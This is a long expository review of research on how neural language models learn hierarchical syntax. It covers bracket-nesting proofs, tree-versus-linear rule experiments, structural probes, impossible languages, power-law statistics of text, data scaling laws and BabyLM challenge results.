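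Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) proved in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* that recurrent networks can come within a constant factor of this minimum. Their construction for an LSTM needs 3m⌈log₂k⌉ − m units. With k = 100,000 kinds of bracket, about the size of a large vocabulary, and a depth of m = 3, it needs 3 · 3 · 17 − 3 = 150 units. A construction with a separate unit for every possible state would need 10²⁰.

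The formula gives four units for two grammatical numbers nested two deep. Gulordava's Italian network had 1,300, so lack of room doesn't explain its failure on the inner verb, although processing a sentence also takes work that matching brackets doesn't, such as telling subjects from other nouns. The network more likely failed because such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so training gave it little reason to develop a second store. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that transformers, too, can recognise and generate brackets nested to a limited depth.

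An LSTM also has a cheaper trick, which is counting. If both gates stay at 1 and the value on offer is +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one, the memory cell holds the number of brackets still open. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) shows that LSTMs can count in this way without a fixed limit, and that trained ones do. The simplest recurrent networks and the GRU, a slimmed-down relative of the LSTM, can't, because they squeeze their states into a fixed range. (The result lets the precision grow slowly with the length of the text, since a bigger count takes more bits.)

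Counting is enough to check that one kind of bracket is correctly nested, but not two kinds together. In the string ( [ ) ], each kind has one opening and one closing bracket, and neither count drops below zero, but the pairs cross instead of nesting. A network that only counts would accept this string. So evidence that a network can track depth, such as Karpathy's cell that became more active with deeper indentation, doesn't show that it can track which subject belongs to which verb.

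### When both rules fit the data

Real text contains some sentences that only the tree rule gets right. What does a network learn from training data without them? The question comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that, for certain rules, children rarely hear such sentences but all learn the tree rule anyway. He concluded that people are born with a bias towards it.

His standard example is the English question. A speaker could form one by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause (the tree rule). Both rules turn "The dog does chase the cat that can climb" into "Does the dog chase the cat that can climb?" But for "The dog that can climb does sleep", the tree rule gives "Does the dog that can climb sleep?" and the linear rule gives "Can the dog that climb does sleep?"

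McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent networks only on questions of the first type and tested them on the second. One network reads the statement and another writes the question. In a second task, the networks put a past-tense sentence into the present, so "my zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "my zebra by the yaks swims". In training, the noun nearest the verb always had the same number (singular or plural) as the subject. The table gives the percentage of test sentences on which the networks followed the tree rule (median over 100 random starting points). "Attention" means the writing network could look back at individual words of the input.

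| Network | Questions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2 | 4 |
| GRU, attention by position | 78 | 0 |
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64 | 0 |
| GRU, with brackets marking the phrases | 35 | 0 |
| Network wired along the correct tree | 99 | 94 |
| Network wired along a tree that always branches right | 5 | 7 |

Some plain networks followed the tree rule on questions, but none did on verbs. Only the network that was given each sentence's correct tree, and computed along it, followed the rule on both. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a preference for the tree rule like that of human learners may have to come from structure built into the network.

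This result reflected the networks' biases, not limits on what they could learn. When the team added sentences consistent with only one rule, the plain GRU and the tree network each learned that rule, whichever it was, with 100% accuracy on questions and over 90% on verbs.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that earlier studies of transformers had ended training too early. Those studies stopped when accuracy on familiar types of sentence levelled off, and they reported scores below 20% on unfamiliar types. Murty's team trained for 300,000 steps. Long after accuracy on the familiar types had levelled off, accuracy on the unfamiliar ones rose to an average of about 80%, and some networks became nearly perfect. Among networks with two to ten layers, those of intermediate depth improved in this way most often.

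Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-shaped computation approximated what each transformer did to a sentence. Networks generalised best at the depth where the approximation was closest. Oddly, the best-fitting trees moved towards the correct grammar in all the networks, including those that went on to apply the linear rule.

### Why predicting every word helps

McCoy's recurrent networks and Murty's transformers differed in architecture, but they also differed in what they had to predict. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, separated the two. Suppose a statement and its question together make 21 tokens, 11 for the statement and its marker and 10 for the question. A language model's loss covers all of them:

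−Σ log p(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1}), for i from 1 to 21

In training like McCoy's, the loss is summed only over positions 12 to 21, so the network is trained to write the question but not to predict the statement.

Ahuja's team compared five such objectives on five tasks, with several random starts each. Only the full language-modelling loss consistently led transformers to follow the tree rule. On English questions the average was about 76%, with some runs at 100% and others well below. A GRU trained with the full loss also followed the tree rule on questions, but the same GRU trained only on the output did not. So a sequential network can favour the tree rule, at least on that task.

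They propose that the linear rule is simple only if the network has nothing to do but form questions. A network that has to predict every word must model the whole sentence, and a grammar built from reusable phrases can be shorter than one that lists sequences. To check this, they wrote phrase-based and linear grammars for one of the tasks and scored each on simplicity and fit to the training data. Transformers tended to follow the tree rule where the phrase-based grammar scored higher, but failed to follow it in a case where the linear grammar scored higher.

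Ahuja's team also looked for the two rules inside one network. Halfway through learning to form questions, a transformer got 30% of the sentences that distinguish the rules right. By switching off some of its attention heads (the parts that compute weighted averages over earlier words), they found a smaller network inside it that got 100%, and by switching off a different set they found one that got 0%, which is what the linear rule gives. This procedure might create a rule instead of finding one, but it found neither rule in untrained networks. The smaller network that followed the linear rule was still there at the end of training. It failed to form only when the training data included 10,000 sentences that contradicted the linear rule, alongside the 100,000 that fitted both rules.

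The training data also affect which rule a network learns, even when they don't directly settle which rule is correct. In these experiments the networks also have to copy statements, some of which have a clause inside the subject. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, removed the copied statements of this type and trained 50 transformers, all of which followed the linear rule. When the copying task contained only statements of this type, the networks strongly favoured the tree rule. To copy "the dog that can climb does sleep" by predicting each word, a network has to connect "does" to "dog" across another verb, and a list of neighbouring words doesn't help with that. With mixed data, some runs swung back and forth between the rules throughout training, while those that settled followed the tree rule either 100% or 0% of the time.

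Even so, plain transformers don't always follow the tree rule. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) reports that they followed it on German questions and when turning active sentences into passive ones, but not on a version of the verb task. Adding a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, improved the results overall, though the best stack network still tended to follow the linear rule on those verbs.

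### Trees as distances

These experiments infer the rule from the answers. Another approach is to look for the tree in a layer's activity. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning built a probe for this, the structural probe. Let h_i be the representation of word i, and B a table of adjustable numbers. The probe measures

d²(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

and training adjusts B until d² is as close as possible to the number of steps between the two words in a tree drawn by linguists. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the word "cabinet" stands right beside "rust", and "keys" is four places away. In the tree it is the other way round: "keys" is one step from "rust", and "cabinet" is two, because the path runs through "keys". If a single B gives the right distances for sentences it was not trained on, the layer holds information about the tree.

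The distance is squared so that it can equal the number of steps between two points in the tree. If each step has its own direction, at right angles to the others, then two steps of length 1 give a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2, by Pythagoras, and three steps give 3. Unsquared distances would not add up this way. Any tree can be represented with its steps at right angles in a space with enough dimensions.

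Distance alone doesn't distinguish a subject from an object, since both are one step from the verb. The polar probe, described in detail in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), keeps the distance formula but also requires differences between words with the same grammatical relation to point the same way. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) reports that in part of the models' activity, distance shows whether two words are related and direction shows how. The test covered only English, and the probe learns from trees that people have drawn, so it can find only the kind of grammar its makers already had in mind.

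As with the probes for word boundaries, the probe itself may do some of the learning. If a layer has 768 units and B maps them to 64 dimensions, B has 49,152 adjustable numbers, enough to learn something about English from the training trees. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test on an untrained network or by training the probe on random labels. If the probe learns random labels just as well, its accuracy mostly reflects its ability to memorise.

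To find out whether a network uses the tree, researchers have to intervene in the network, as Lakretz's team did with the number units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did something similar with seven openly available language models. For each of 67 points of English grammar, they located the units that responded most strongly, and showed that the models' performance on grammar depends on those units. Different kinds of agreement shared many of the same units: a subject with its verb, "these" with its noun, and "herself" with the person it refers to. The team found the same pattern in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, the units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more between languages with similar structure.

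Shared units are hard to explain if a model has only memorised which words go together, because "these" and "herself" have hardly any neighbours in common. But a model could use the same units to apply the nearest-noun rule everywhere, so tests of this kind still need sentences with attractors.

Two papers from late 2026 examine subject-verb agreement in more detail. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* analyses how a small Pythia model encodes agreement, and confirms the findings on two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* studies Pythia models of several sizes, trained from different random starts. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, with a phrase like "to the cabinet" between subject and verb, so any difference in the model's activity must come from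 that one change. It then tests whether the parts it finds also handle sentences with a clause in the middle, which distinguishes a rule about subjects from a pattern tied to one type of phrase.

### Languages that nobody speaks

Chomsky also argues that language models learn "impossible" languages, which have rules that no human language has, as easily as real ones. One such rule might put "not" after the fourth word of every sentence, whatever the words are. If a model learns such a language as easily as English, he argues, we learn nothing about human language from its success with English.

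In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training models on altered versions of English, and reported that the models had more trouble learning them than ordinary English. Later work suggests that this result does not hold generally. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that they never compared their impossible languages with one whose rules depend on phrases, which is the comparison Chomsky's argument calls for. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) reviews the experiments so far and finds that models learned many of the impossible languages about as easily as real ones, and had the most trouble with those whose words were randomly shuffled.

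Shuffled text is a poor test of whether networks learn grammar. Ten different words can stand in 10!, or about 3.6 million, orders, so shuffling them adds up to 21.8 bits to a sentence that no learner could predict. Reversed text is a fairer test because reversing a sentence loses no information, and an ideal predictor would have the same total loss in both directions. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained the small GPT-2 on natural text, on a reversed version, and on a version with an unnatural rule for negation. The final losses were 0.83, 1.81 and 1.63 respectively, although the team had expected no difference. The team trained only one model per language, and if reversing the text changed how the tokenizer split the words, some of the gap between natural and reversed text comes from that.

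Results from more languages are less favourable to the models. *Anything Goes?* (2025) finds that GPT-2 usually learns a real language better than altered versions of it, but does not learn every real language better than every impossible one. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applies Kallini's method to other languages and often finds the impossible version easier to learn.

Chomsky seems to be largely right that these models have no strong built-in preference for the kinds of grammar that people use. That is a serious problem for treating them as a theory of how children learn, but much less of a problem for the claim that networks can learn a hierarchy from text. McCoy's plain recurrent networks could learn the tree rule or the linear rule, depending on what their data supported, and being able to learn an unnatural rule doesn't prevent a network from learning a natural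 one. Because the built-in preference is weak, a transformer that follows the tree rule on English must have learned it mostly from its training sentences and from having to predict every word of them.

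## How does the amount of text limit the context a network can use?

To learn that "keys" decides the verb in "the keys to the cabinet are", a network needs enough text to distinguish the dependence between words several places apart from chance. In Cagnetta and Wyart's artificial grammars, the number of examples needed rose steeply with distance. Whether ordinary text imposes the same limit depends on how quickly the dependence between its symbols weakens with distance.

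### Chains and trees

Mutual information measures how much knowing one symbol helps in guessing another, in bits:

I(X, Y) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols a and b and is zero when the two positions are independent. It also works for letters, which have no numerical values to multiply or average.

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured how the mutual information between two symbols falls with the distance d between them in Wikipedia, a French corpus, articles from the magazine Slate, a human chromosome and a Bach partita. In all of them it fell roughly as a power law, d^(−k), where k is a constant. Under a power law, the dependence shrinks by the same factor each time the distance doubles, whereas under exponential decay it shrinks by the same factor with every extra step and so soon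 disappears.

A Markov chain produces exponential decay because each symbol depends only on the one before it, and any influence has to travel through every symbol in between. Lin and Tegmark proved that no Markov chain can produce power-law decay, and that hidden Markov models, in which a chain of hidden states emits the symbols, also produce exponential decay. A chain could in principle use more context by treating the last τ symbols as one state, but with an alphabet of only four symbols and τ = 1,000, its table of probabilities would need more than 4^1000 entries.

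A tree connects distant symbols by a shorter path than a chain does. Take a language with two symbols, + and −, and suppose each symbol copies its predecessor in a chain, or its parent in a binary tree, 95% of the time. Either way, each step multiplies the correlation by 0.9. Two symbols at distance n are n steps apart in the chain, but typically only about 2 log₂ n steps apart in the tree, where the path goes up to their nearest common ancestor and back down.

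| Distance | Steps in the chain | Correlation | Steps in the tree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.43 | 6 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.001 | 12 | 0.28 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10⁻⁴⁷ | 20 | 0.12 |

Each doubling of the distance d adds only two steps in the tree, so it multiplies the correlation by 0.9² = 0.81. The correlation decays exponentially with the number of steps, but the number of steps grows only logarithmically with distance, so the correlation follows a power law, d^(−k).

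Lin and Tegmark proved that some context-free grammars behave like this, but not all do. The ten-symbol grammar discussed earlier, for example, had a tree but no correlations between its symbols.

A power law also doesn't prove that there is a tree. In physics, power laws often appear when a system is exactly at a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. If trees also needed such fine tuning, they would be a poor explanation for something so common in text. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) tested whether they do. Kühn and Rosenow drew random grammars with 16 symbols and ten levels, which give strings of 1,024 symbols, and computed the exact probability of every next symbol. They then raised each probability to the power 1/T and rescaled, as language models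 do when a user changes the "temperature" T. Lowering T shifts probability towards the most likely symbols, while raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

At every temperature tested, the mutual information fell roughly as a power law. The exponent changed smoothly with temperature, and no temperature stood out. A power law fitted better than an exponential at every temperature, by a wide margin at T = 1 and above but only slightly at the lowest temperatures. The evidence at high temperatures is weaker than it seems, because as few as three levels of the tree rose above the sampling noise. The tree also has the same shape for every string in these languages, which isn't true of English.

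Lin and Tegmark noted that, in their original measurements, poems seemed to account for much of the long-distance information in the French sample, and markup code for much of it in Wikipedia. Rhymes and closing tags are real dependencies that a network has to learn, but they aren't what people usually mean by the hierarchy of language.

Recurrent networks can reproduce at least part of the effect. Lin and Tegmark trained a three-layer LSTM on Wikipedia, used it to generate a megabyte of text, and measured that text in the same way. Its mutual information fell as a rough power law with a similar slope, but was clearly lower at long distances than in the real text. Beyond about five letters, a Markov model of letter pairs captured less than a fifth as much mutual information as the LSTM, despite having about a thousand times as many parameters.

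### When a dependence becomes visible

A power law means that distant symbols still carry information, but a network may not have enough text to find it. Suppose that two particular tokens would occur 50 places apart 100 times in a text by chance, and that a real dependence raises the count to 110. A count of 100 typically varies by about √100 = 10, so the ten extra occurrences could easily be due to chance. In a text 16 times as long, the expected count is 1,600 by chance and 1,760 with the dependence, while the random variation is only about 40, so the excess is hard to miss. Halving the strength of a dependence quadruples the text needed to detect it.

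Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, built a theory of learning from text on this comparison. For each distance n, they make a table with one entry for every pair of tokens μ and ν:

C(n) = P(μ, then ν after n places) − P(μ) P(ν)

Its largest singular value, a standard measure of a table's dominant pattern, gives the strength of the strongest dependence at that distance. They assume that this strength falls as n^(−β). With P tokens of text, the sampling noise is about 1/√P. The dependence rises above the noise when n^(−β) exceeds 1/√P, up to a constant, so the text needed grows like

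P ∝ n^(2β)

Turned around, P tokens of text let a network use context up to a horizon of about n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

To get from the horizon to the loss, they need a second property of text. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that can use the previous n tokens. More context can only help, so H_n falls towards a floor H_∞, the part of the loss that no amount of text removes. They assume that

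H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

A network that makes full use of its horizon has a loss close to H_n at n = n*. Substituting the horizon gives

loss − H_∞ ∝ (P^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

Both exponents are properties of the text, so two quite different networks trained on the same text should improve at the same rate.

This works only if the network quickly learns to use the tokens inside its horizon. If the remaining error at distance n shrinks as P^(−δ) once the dependence there is visible, then the total error over all distances up to the horizon shrinks as P^(−δ) or P^(−γ/(2β)), whichever is slower. Cagnetta and colleagues checked the condition on contexts of up to 12 tokens, using only training sets at least ten times larger than the threshold. All the measured values of δ were well above γ/(2β).

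Shallow networks and methods that count token sequences are expected to fail on long contexts because of the curse of dimensionality. If that is right, the amount of text limits how far back a network can usefully look, and depth lets it use the context within that limit.

### Two collections of text

The team measured both exponents in TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, using a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens for both. They could get β by counting pairs, but they couldn't get H_n by counting because most long contexts occur only once. Instead they used the losses of trained networks, which can't fall below H_n on average. As the training text grew, the losses for short contexts settled at nearly the same values for a GPT-2-style transformer, a Llama-style transformer and Mamba, a state-space network. This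 agreement is good evidence that the values are properties of the text.

They then trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes and fitted the rate at which the loss fell. The ranges for the fits are 95% intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
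| Fit to the first 5 training-set sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fit to all the sizes considered | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The fits agree with the predictions, but on TinyStories the agreement weakens as the fit includes more points, and with all 12 sizes the ranges barely overlap.

For TinyStories, using ten times as much context takes 10^(2 × 0.88), or about 58 times as much text, and lowers the reducible loss only to 10^(−0.325), or 47%, of what it was. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.185), or about 42 times as much text. For WikiText, ten times the context takes about 76 times as much text, and halving the reducible loss takes about 136 times as much. The error on β is large enough that the 76 could be anything from 36 to 160.

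A stricter test is to examine the loss at each context length separately. If the account is right, the loss for a context of 16 tokens should follow the same curve as the loss for 8, after a fixed rescaling, but with 2^1.76, or about 3.4, times as much text. When the team rescaled all the curves using the measured γ and β, the curves coincided for both collections, but they did not when the team used values of β outside the measured range. The exception is the Llama-style model on TinyStories. Its curves matched best at a β of about 0.65, which would predict an exponent of 0.25, yet its overall loss still fell at a rate compatible with 0.185, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

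The team's claim that the theory has "no free parameters" needs a small qualification, because the γ used in the prediction comes from the losses of networks like those whose improvement it predicts. Although γ is measured by comparing context lengths at a fixed amount of text, and the improvement by comparing amounts of text, γ is less independent of the improvement than β, which can be measured without a network. The WikiText γ also comes from only three points, because the losses at longer contexts had not settled.

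### Models built as trees

If the statistics of text come from something like a tree, a model built as a tree should predict text well. In November, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What's in a Tree?* with models they call tree-grams. A tree-gram reads a window of n tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers. At each level it merges neighbouring vectors z₁ and z₂ into one:

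h = W(z₁ ⊙ z₂)

Here ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and W is a table of learned weights. A small network then processes the result. A window of 32 tokens shrinks to 17 vectors, then 9, 5, 3 and 2, and a second pass back down the tree produces the prediction. The network learns what the merged vectors represent during training, within a tree whose shape the designers chose.

Tree-grams trained on 529 million tokens of TinyStories matched the best available estimates of H_n up to a window of about 8 tokens. These estimates are the losses that well-trained deep models agree on. Methods based on counting were already limited at that length because 60% of the eight-token sequences in the text appeared only once. Beyond 8 tokens, the tree-grams kept improving but fell behind deep transformers.

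The reference models had trained on more text, so Das and colleagues also trained transformers of 1 to 12 layers with the same parameter count and training budget as the tree-grams. The tree-grams did better at short windows, but the deeper transformers did better at long ones. As the vectors grew, the tree-grams' loss at 32 tokens fell steadily, whereas shallow transformers soon stopped improving.

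A purely tree-shaped account of text therefore works only up to roughly the length of a phrase. Even a short sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" has nine words. It is less clear why the account fails on longer text. Das and colleagues warn that they may not have found the best way to train tree-grams. Another possible reason is that a distant token's influence has to pass through several merged vectors, while a transformer can look back at the token directly. The tree also has the same shape for every sentence, so its branches often cut across phrases.

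Seven different tree shapes reached almost the same overall loss. A model allowed to choose among 36,720 shapes concentrated on a few, but which few depended on its random starting point. The advantage over counting therefore seems to come mainly from combining neighbouring symbols in stages, and little of it from dividing sentences where a linguist would. This is relevant to whether networks build features from text in stages, but a good tree-gram is no evidence that a network has found English grammar.

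### Power laws without distant dependencies

The smooth power laws that researchers find whenever they train language models on more text might suggest that text has long-range structure. Dębowski goes some way towards this inference in *There are fewer facts than words*. The paper describes power-law learning curves as equivalent to power-law growth of the mutual information between ever longer blocks of text, in languages as different as English, Russian and Korean.

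Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, give a reason for caution. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point in a random walk on a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 lines. Only the current point helps predict the next one, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially. Neither the frequency of visits to each point nor the probabilities of the steps follow a power law. The loss still approached its floor as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75, and an exponential curve fitted far worse.

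This result doesn't contradict the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. On a random walk the horizon is one step, and the network reaches it almost at once. All the remaining improvement comes from learning the table of possible moves more accurately, which the theory treats as a separate error with exponent δ. Even simple counting gives a power law for that error, with an exponent of 1. A power-law learning curve on its own is therefore weak evidence of hierarchy. Stronger evidence comes from the curves for different context lengths, which line up after rescaling with a β measured from the text.

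Barkeshli and colleagues also varied how language-like the data were. They trained two-layer transformers on four kinds of text. The data exponent averaged 0.55 on text generated from the frequencies of token pairs, 0.47 on text generated by one-layer transformers, 0.46 on text generated by two-layer transformers, and 0.41 on real educational web pages. The slower improvement on real text would be expected if it has more distant structure to find. The gap between the token-pair text and the real text is larger than the typical spread between model sizes, but the last three averages are too close together to rank with confidence.

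These exponents are more than twice those for TinyStories and WikiText, partly because the two groups fit their curves differently. Barkeshli and colleagues fit the irreducible loss as an unknown constant together with the exponent, and they report that leaving this constant out can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Cagnetta and colleagues fit the total loss. If 40% of the total is reducible and that part shrinks with an exponent of 0.46, the total falls with a slope of only 0.4 × 0.46, or about 0.18, over that stretch. The two sets of numbers could therefore describe much the same kind of improvement. But the fitting method is only a partial explanation, because the groups also used different text, and Barkeshli and colleagues trained on each text only once while Cagnetta and colleagues went through it many times.

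The fitting problem affects some conclusions more than others. Cagnetta's team measured γ and the learning curves in the same way, so leaving in the irreducible loss should lower both γ and the learning curves' exponent, and the prediction can still match the experiment. The estimate that ten times the context takes 58 times the text depends only on β. The estimate that halving the reducible loss takes 42 times the text is much less certain, since a learning-curve exponent of 0.46 would reduce it to between four and five times.

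### From millions of tokens to trillions

The experiments reached a horizon of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. The largest models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. If 529 million tokens of TinyStories give a horizon of 30 tokens, and the same rule holds at any scale, ten trillion tokens would extend the horizon to about 8,000 tokens. A horizon of 100,000 tokens would take about 800 trillion.

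The rule may well not hold at long distances. Most TinyStories end within 200 tokens, so they contain no information about longer distances. In WikiText the decay changes slope at around 32 tokens, and the team fitted β only to the distances below that. Books, code and long conversations may have quite different statistics.

Networks may also be able to get around the threshold, which is based on the assumption that a network must detect a dependence separately at each distance. A network can sometimes apply a rule it learned at short range to longer ranges, as convolutional networks did in the artificial grammars. A transformer that has learned to look up a character's name one sentence back might do the same with a name from a much earlier chapter. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that another architecture or training method might learn from text faster than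 their formula allows.

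## How much text, and what kind, does learning grammar take?

Children learn grammar that spans many words from far less language than language models typically train on. This is unexpected because learning from longer contexts takes much more text, so a learner with little text should struggle with such grammar.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lists three estimates for the first five years: 15 to 55 million words, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. The amount of this speech that adults address to the child can differ by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups.

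BERT, a small language model by the standards of 2023, learned from more than three billion words. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from two trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. A child who hears seven million words a year would need more than 200,000 years to hear that many.

### Most grammar comes early

In 2019, more text looked like a poor way to improve a network's grammar. Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, varied the size of recurrent networks and of their training text. Making the networks larger stopped helping beyond a certain point, and each addition of text helped less than the last. They estimated that the networks would need an unrealistically large corpus to match people. Two early transformers, GPT and BERT, were trained on billions of words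 and still did worse than the recurrent networks on some constructions.

Returns do diminish, but the forecast was too pessimistic about transformers. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in blanks. Three models were trained at each of four sizes, 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared with the original, which was trained on about 30 billion.

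Their main grammar test was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, list the average scores as 59% at 1 million words, 73% at 10 million and 80% at 100 million. The models trained on 100 million words were within nine points of people. Training on 300 times as much text, 30 billion words, added only six points.

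Different kinds of grammar took different amounts of text to learn. Nearly all the improvement in agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, came between 1 and 10 million words. Performance on questions like "What did the girl see?", in which "what" is the object of a verb several words later, improved more slowly, up to about 100 million words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agreement was learned sooner because it usually links words that are close together and because it occurs in a large proportion of sentences. The first explanation is what we would expect from the theory of context horizons, but the comparison can't separate the effects of distance and frequency. Even the full RoBERTa never properly learned why "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is fine and "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is odd.

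Probes gave similar results. About 10 million words were enough for 90% of the improvement in syntactic features, while semantic features were still improving slightly after 100 million. But most language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, improved fastest after a billion words and were still improving at 30 billion. The same was true of a test of using common sense to decide what a pronoun refers to, on which performance barely improved before a billion words. Learning grammar therefore takes much less text than learning whatever else these tasks require.

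But a network can represent a grammatical feature long before it tends to rely on it. One test trains a model to label sentences using examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule is whether the sentence contains an adjective, and the other is whether it contains the word "the". The model then has to label "A big dog barked", which has an adjective but no "the". According to Warstadt and colleagues, models like RoBERTa need more than a billion words of text before they tend to follow the grammatical rule. The experiments on the tree rule and the linear rule showed the same gap between representing a feature and relying on it.

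### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on roughly the amount of language a child gets. One track allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years, and another allows 100 million. Transcribed or scripted speech made up 56% of the organisers' first corpus, but 31% of the corpus was film subtitles and only 5% was speech addressed to children. Entrants can use any architecture and, since the second round, any text within the word limit, so they do not have to simulate a child.

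The table gives BLiMP scores, in percent. For comparison, Llama 2 scored 84% in the first round, the original RoBERTa 87%, and individual people agree with the answers nearly 90% of the time.

| Year | System | Words of text | Passes over the text | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT (winner) | 10 million | over 2,000 | 80 |
| 2023 | ELC-BERT (winner) | 100 million | over 450 | 85 |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT (winner) | 100 million | no limit | 86 |
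| 2025 | AMLM-Hard-Decay (winner on language tasks) | 10 million | about 10 | 71 |
| 2025 | Simple Diffusion (winner on language tasks) | 100 million | about 10 | 77 |
| 2026 | Best among ten leading entries, September | 10 million | about 10 | 73 |
| 2026 | Best entry, May | 100 million | about 10 | 81 |

In the 2023 result, ELC-BERT beat Llama 2 on grammar after training on 100 million words, against Llama 2's two trillion tokens, but it read its text hundreds of times. In the smaller track, it made 2,000 passes over 10 million words, which comes to 20 billion words of reading, far more than any person does. Llama 2 was well ahead on the language-understanding tasks, at 84% against 78%, even though it worked only from examples in the prompt and ELC-BERT had extra training on each task.

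The second round had a similar result. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the computation used to train a model and its score. The organisers then limited the words a model could read in training, counting repeats, to 100 million in the smaller track and a billion in the larger one, which usually means ten passes through the training text. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that hundreds of repetitions of every sentence are implausible for a child and favour teams with more computers. Scores then fell, probably mostly because of the limit. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found no strong relationship between computation and scores in the two main tracks once the limit applied.

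The methods that kept working changed the network or its training task. ELC-BERT built on LTG-BERT, a transformer that combined several existing improvements, including extra normalisation and attention that treats a word's content and position separately. In ELC-BERT, each layer received a weighted sum of the outputs of all the layers below it. GPT-BERT kept most of the architecture but trained on two tasks, filling in blanks and predicting the next token. The 2025 winner in the smaller track hid words that its model predicted poorly more often than words it predicted well.

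With 10 million words of text, the organisers' GPT-2 reference model, which only predicts the next token, scored 65.2%, and their GPT-BERT model scored 71.7%, according to *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026). In the comparison by Bazin and colleagues, ten times as much text raised GPT-2's score from 66% to 75%. So the better design raised the score roughly two-thirds as much as ten times the text did.

GPT-BERT has also been hard to beat. In 2025, no entry in the larger track matched the best GPT-BERT reference model on the combined language score (the winner scored 58.4, against 63.0), and in the smaller track the winner led by one point.

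The 2026 scores come from public leaderboards, which differ from the workshop's awards. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry with the highest overall score in the smaller track on 8 September. An AI research system, Qiushi Engine, developed the entry, running the experiments and choosing the next ones itself. Among other changes, it rewrote passages more compactly to fit more content into the word budget, and hid nearby clues so that the model had to use earlier text. The ten entries compared in the paper still scored only 17% to 29% at tracking which objects are in which box after a series of moves. Guessing would score 20% if there were five options, as in the 2025 version of the test.

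A new track in 2026 mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) lists the best scores on grammar pairs in early May as 81% for English, 82% for Dutch and 79% for Chinese, so the results do not seem to depend on anything peculiar to English. However, the tests and the amount of text differed between languages.

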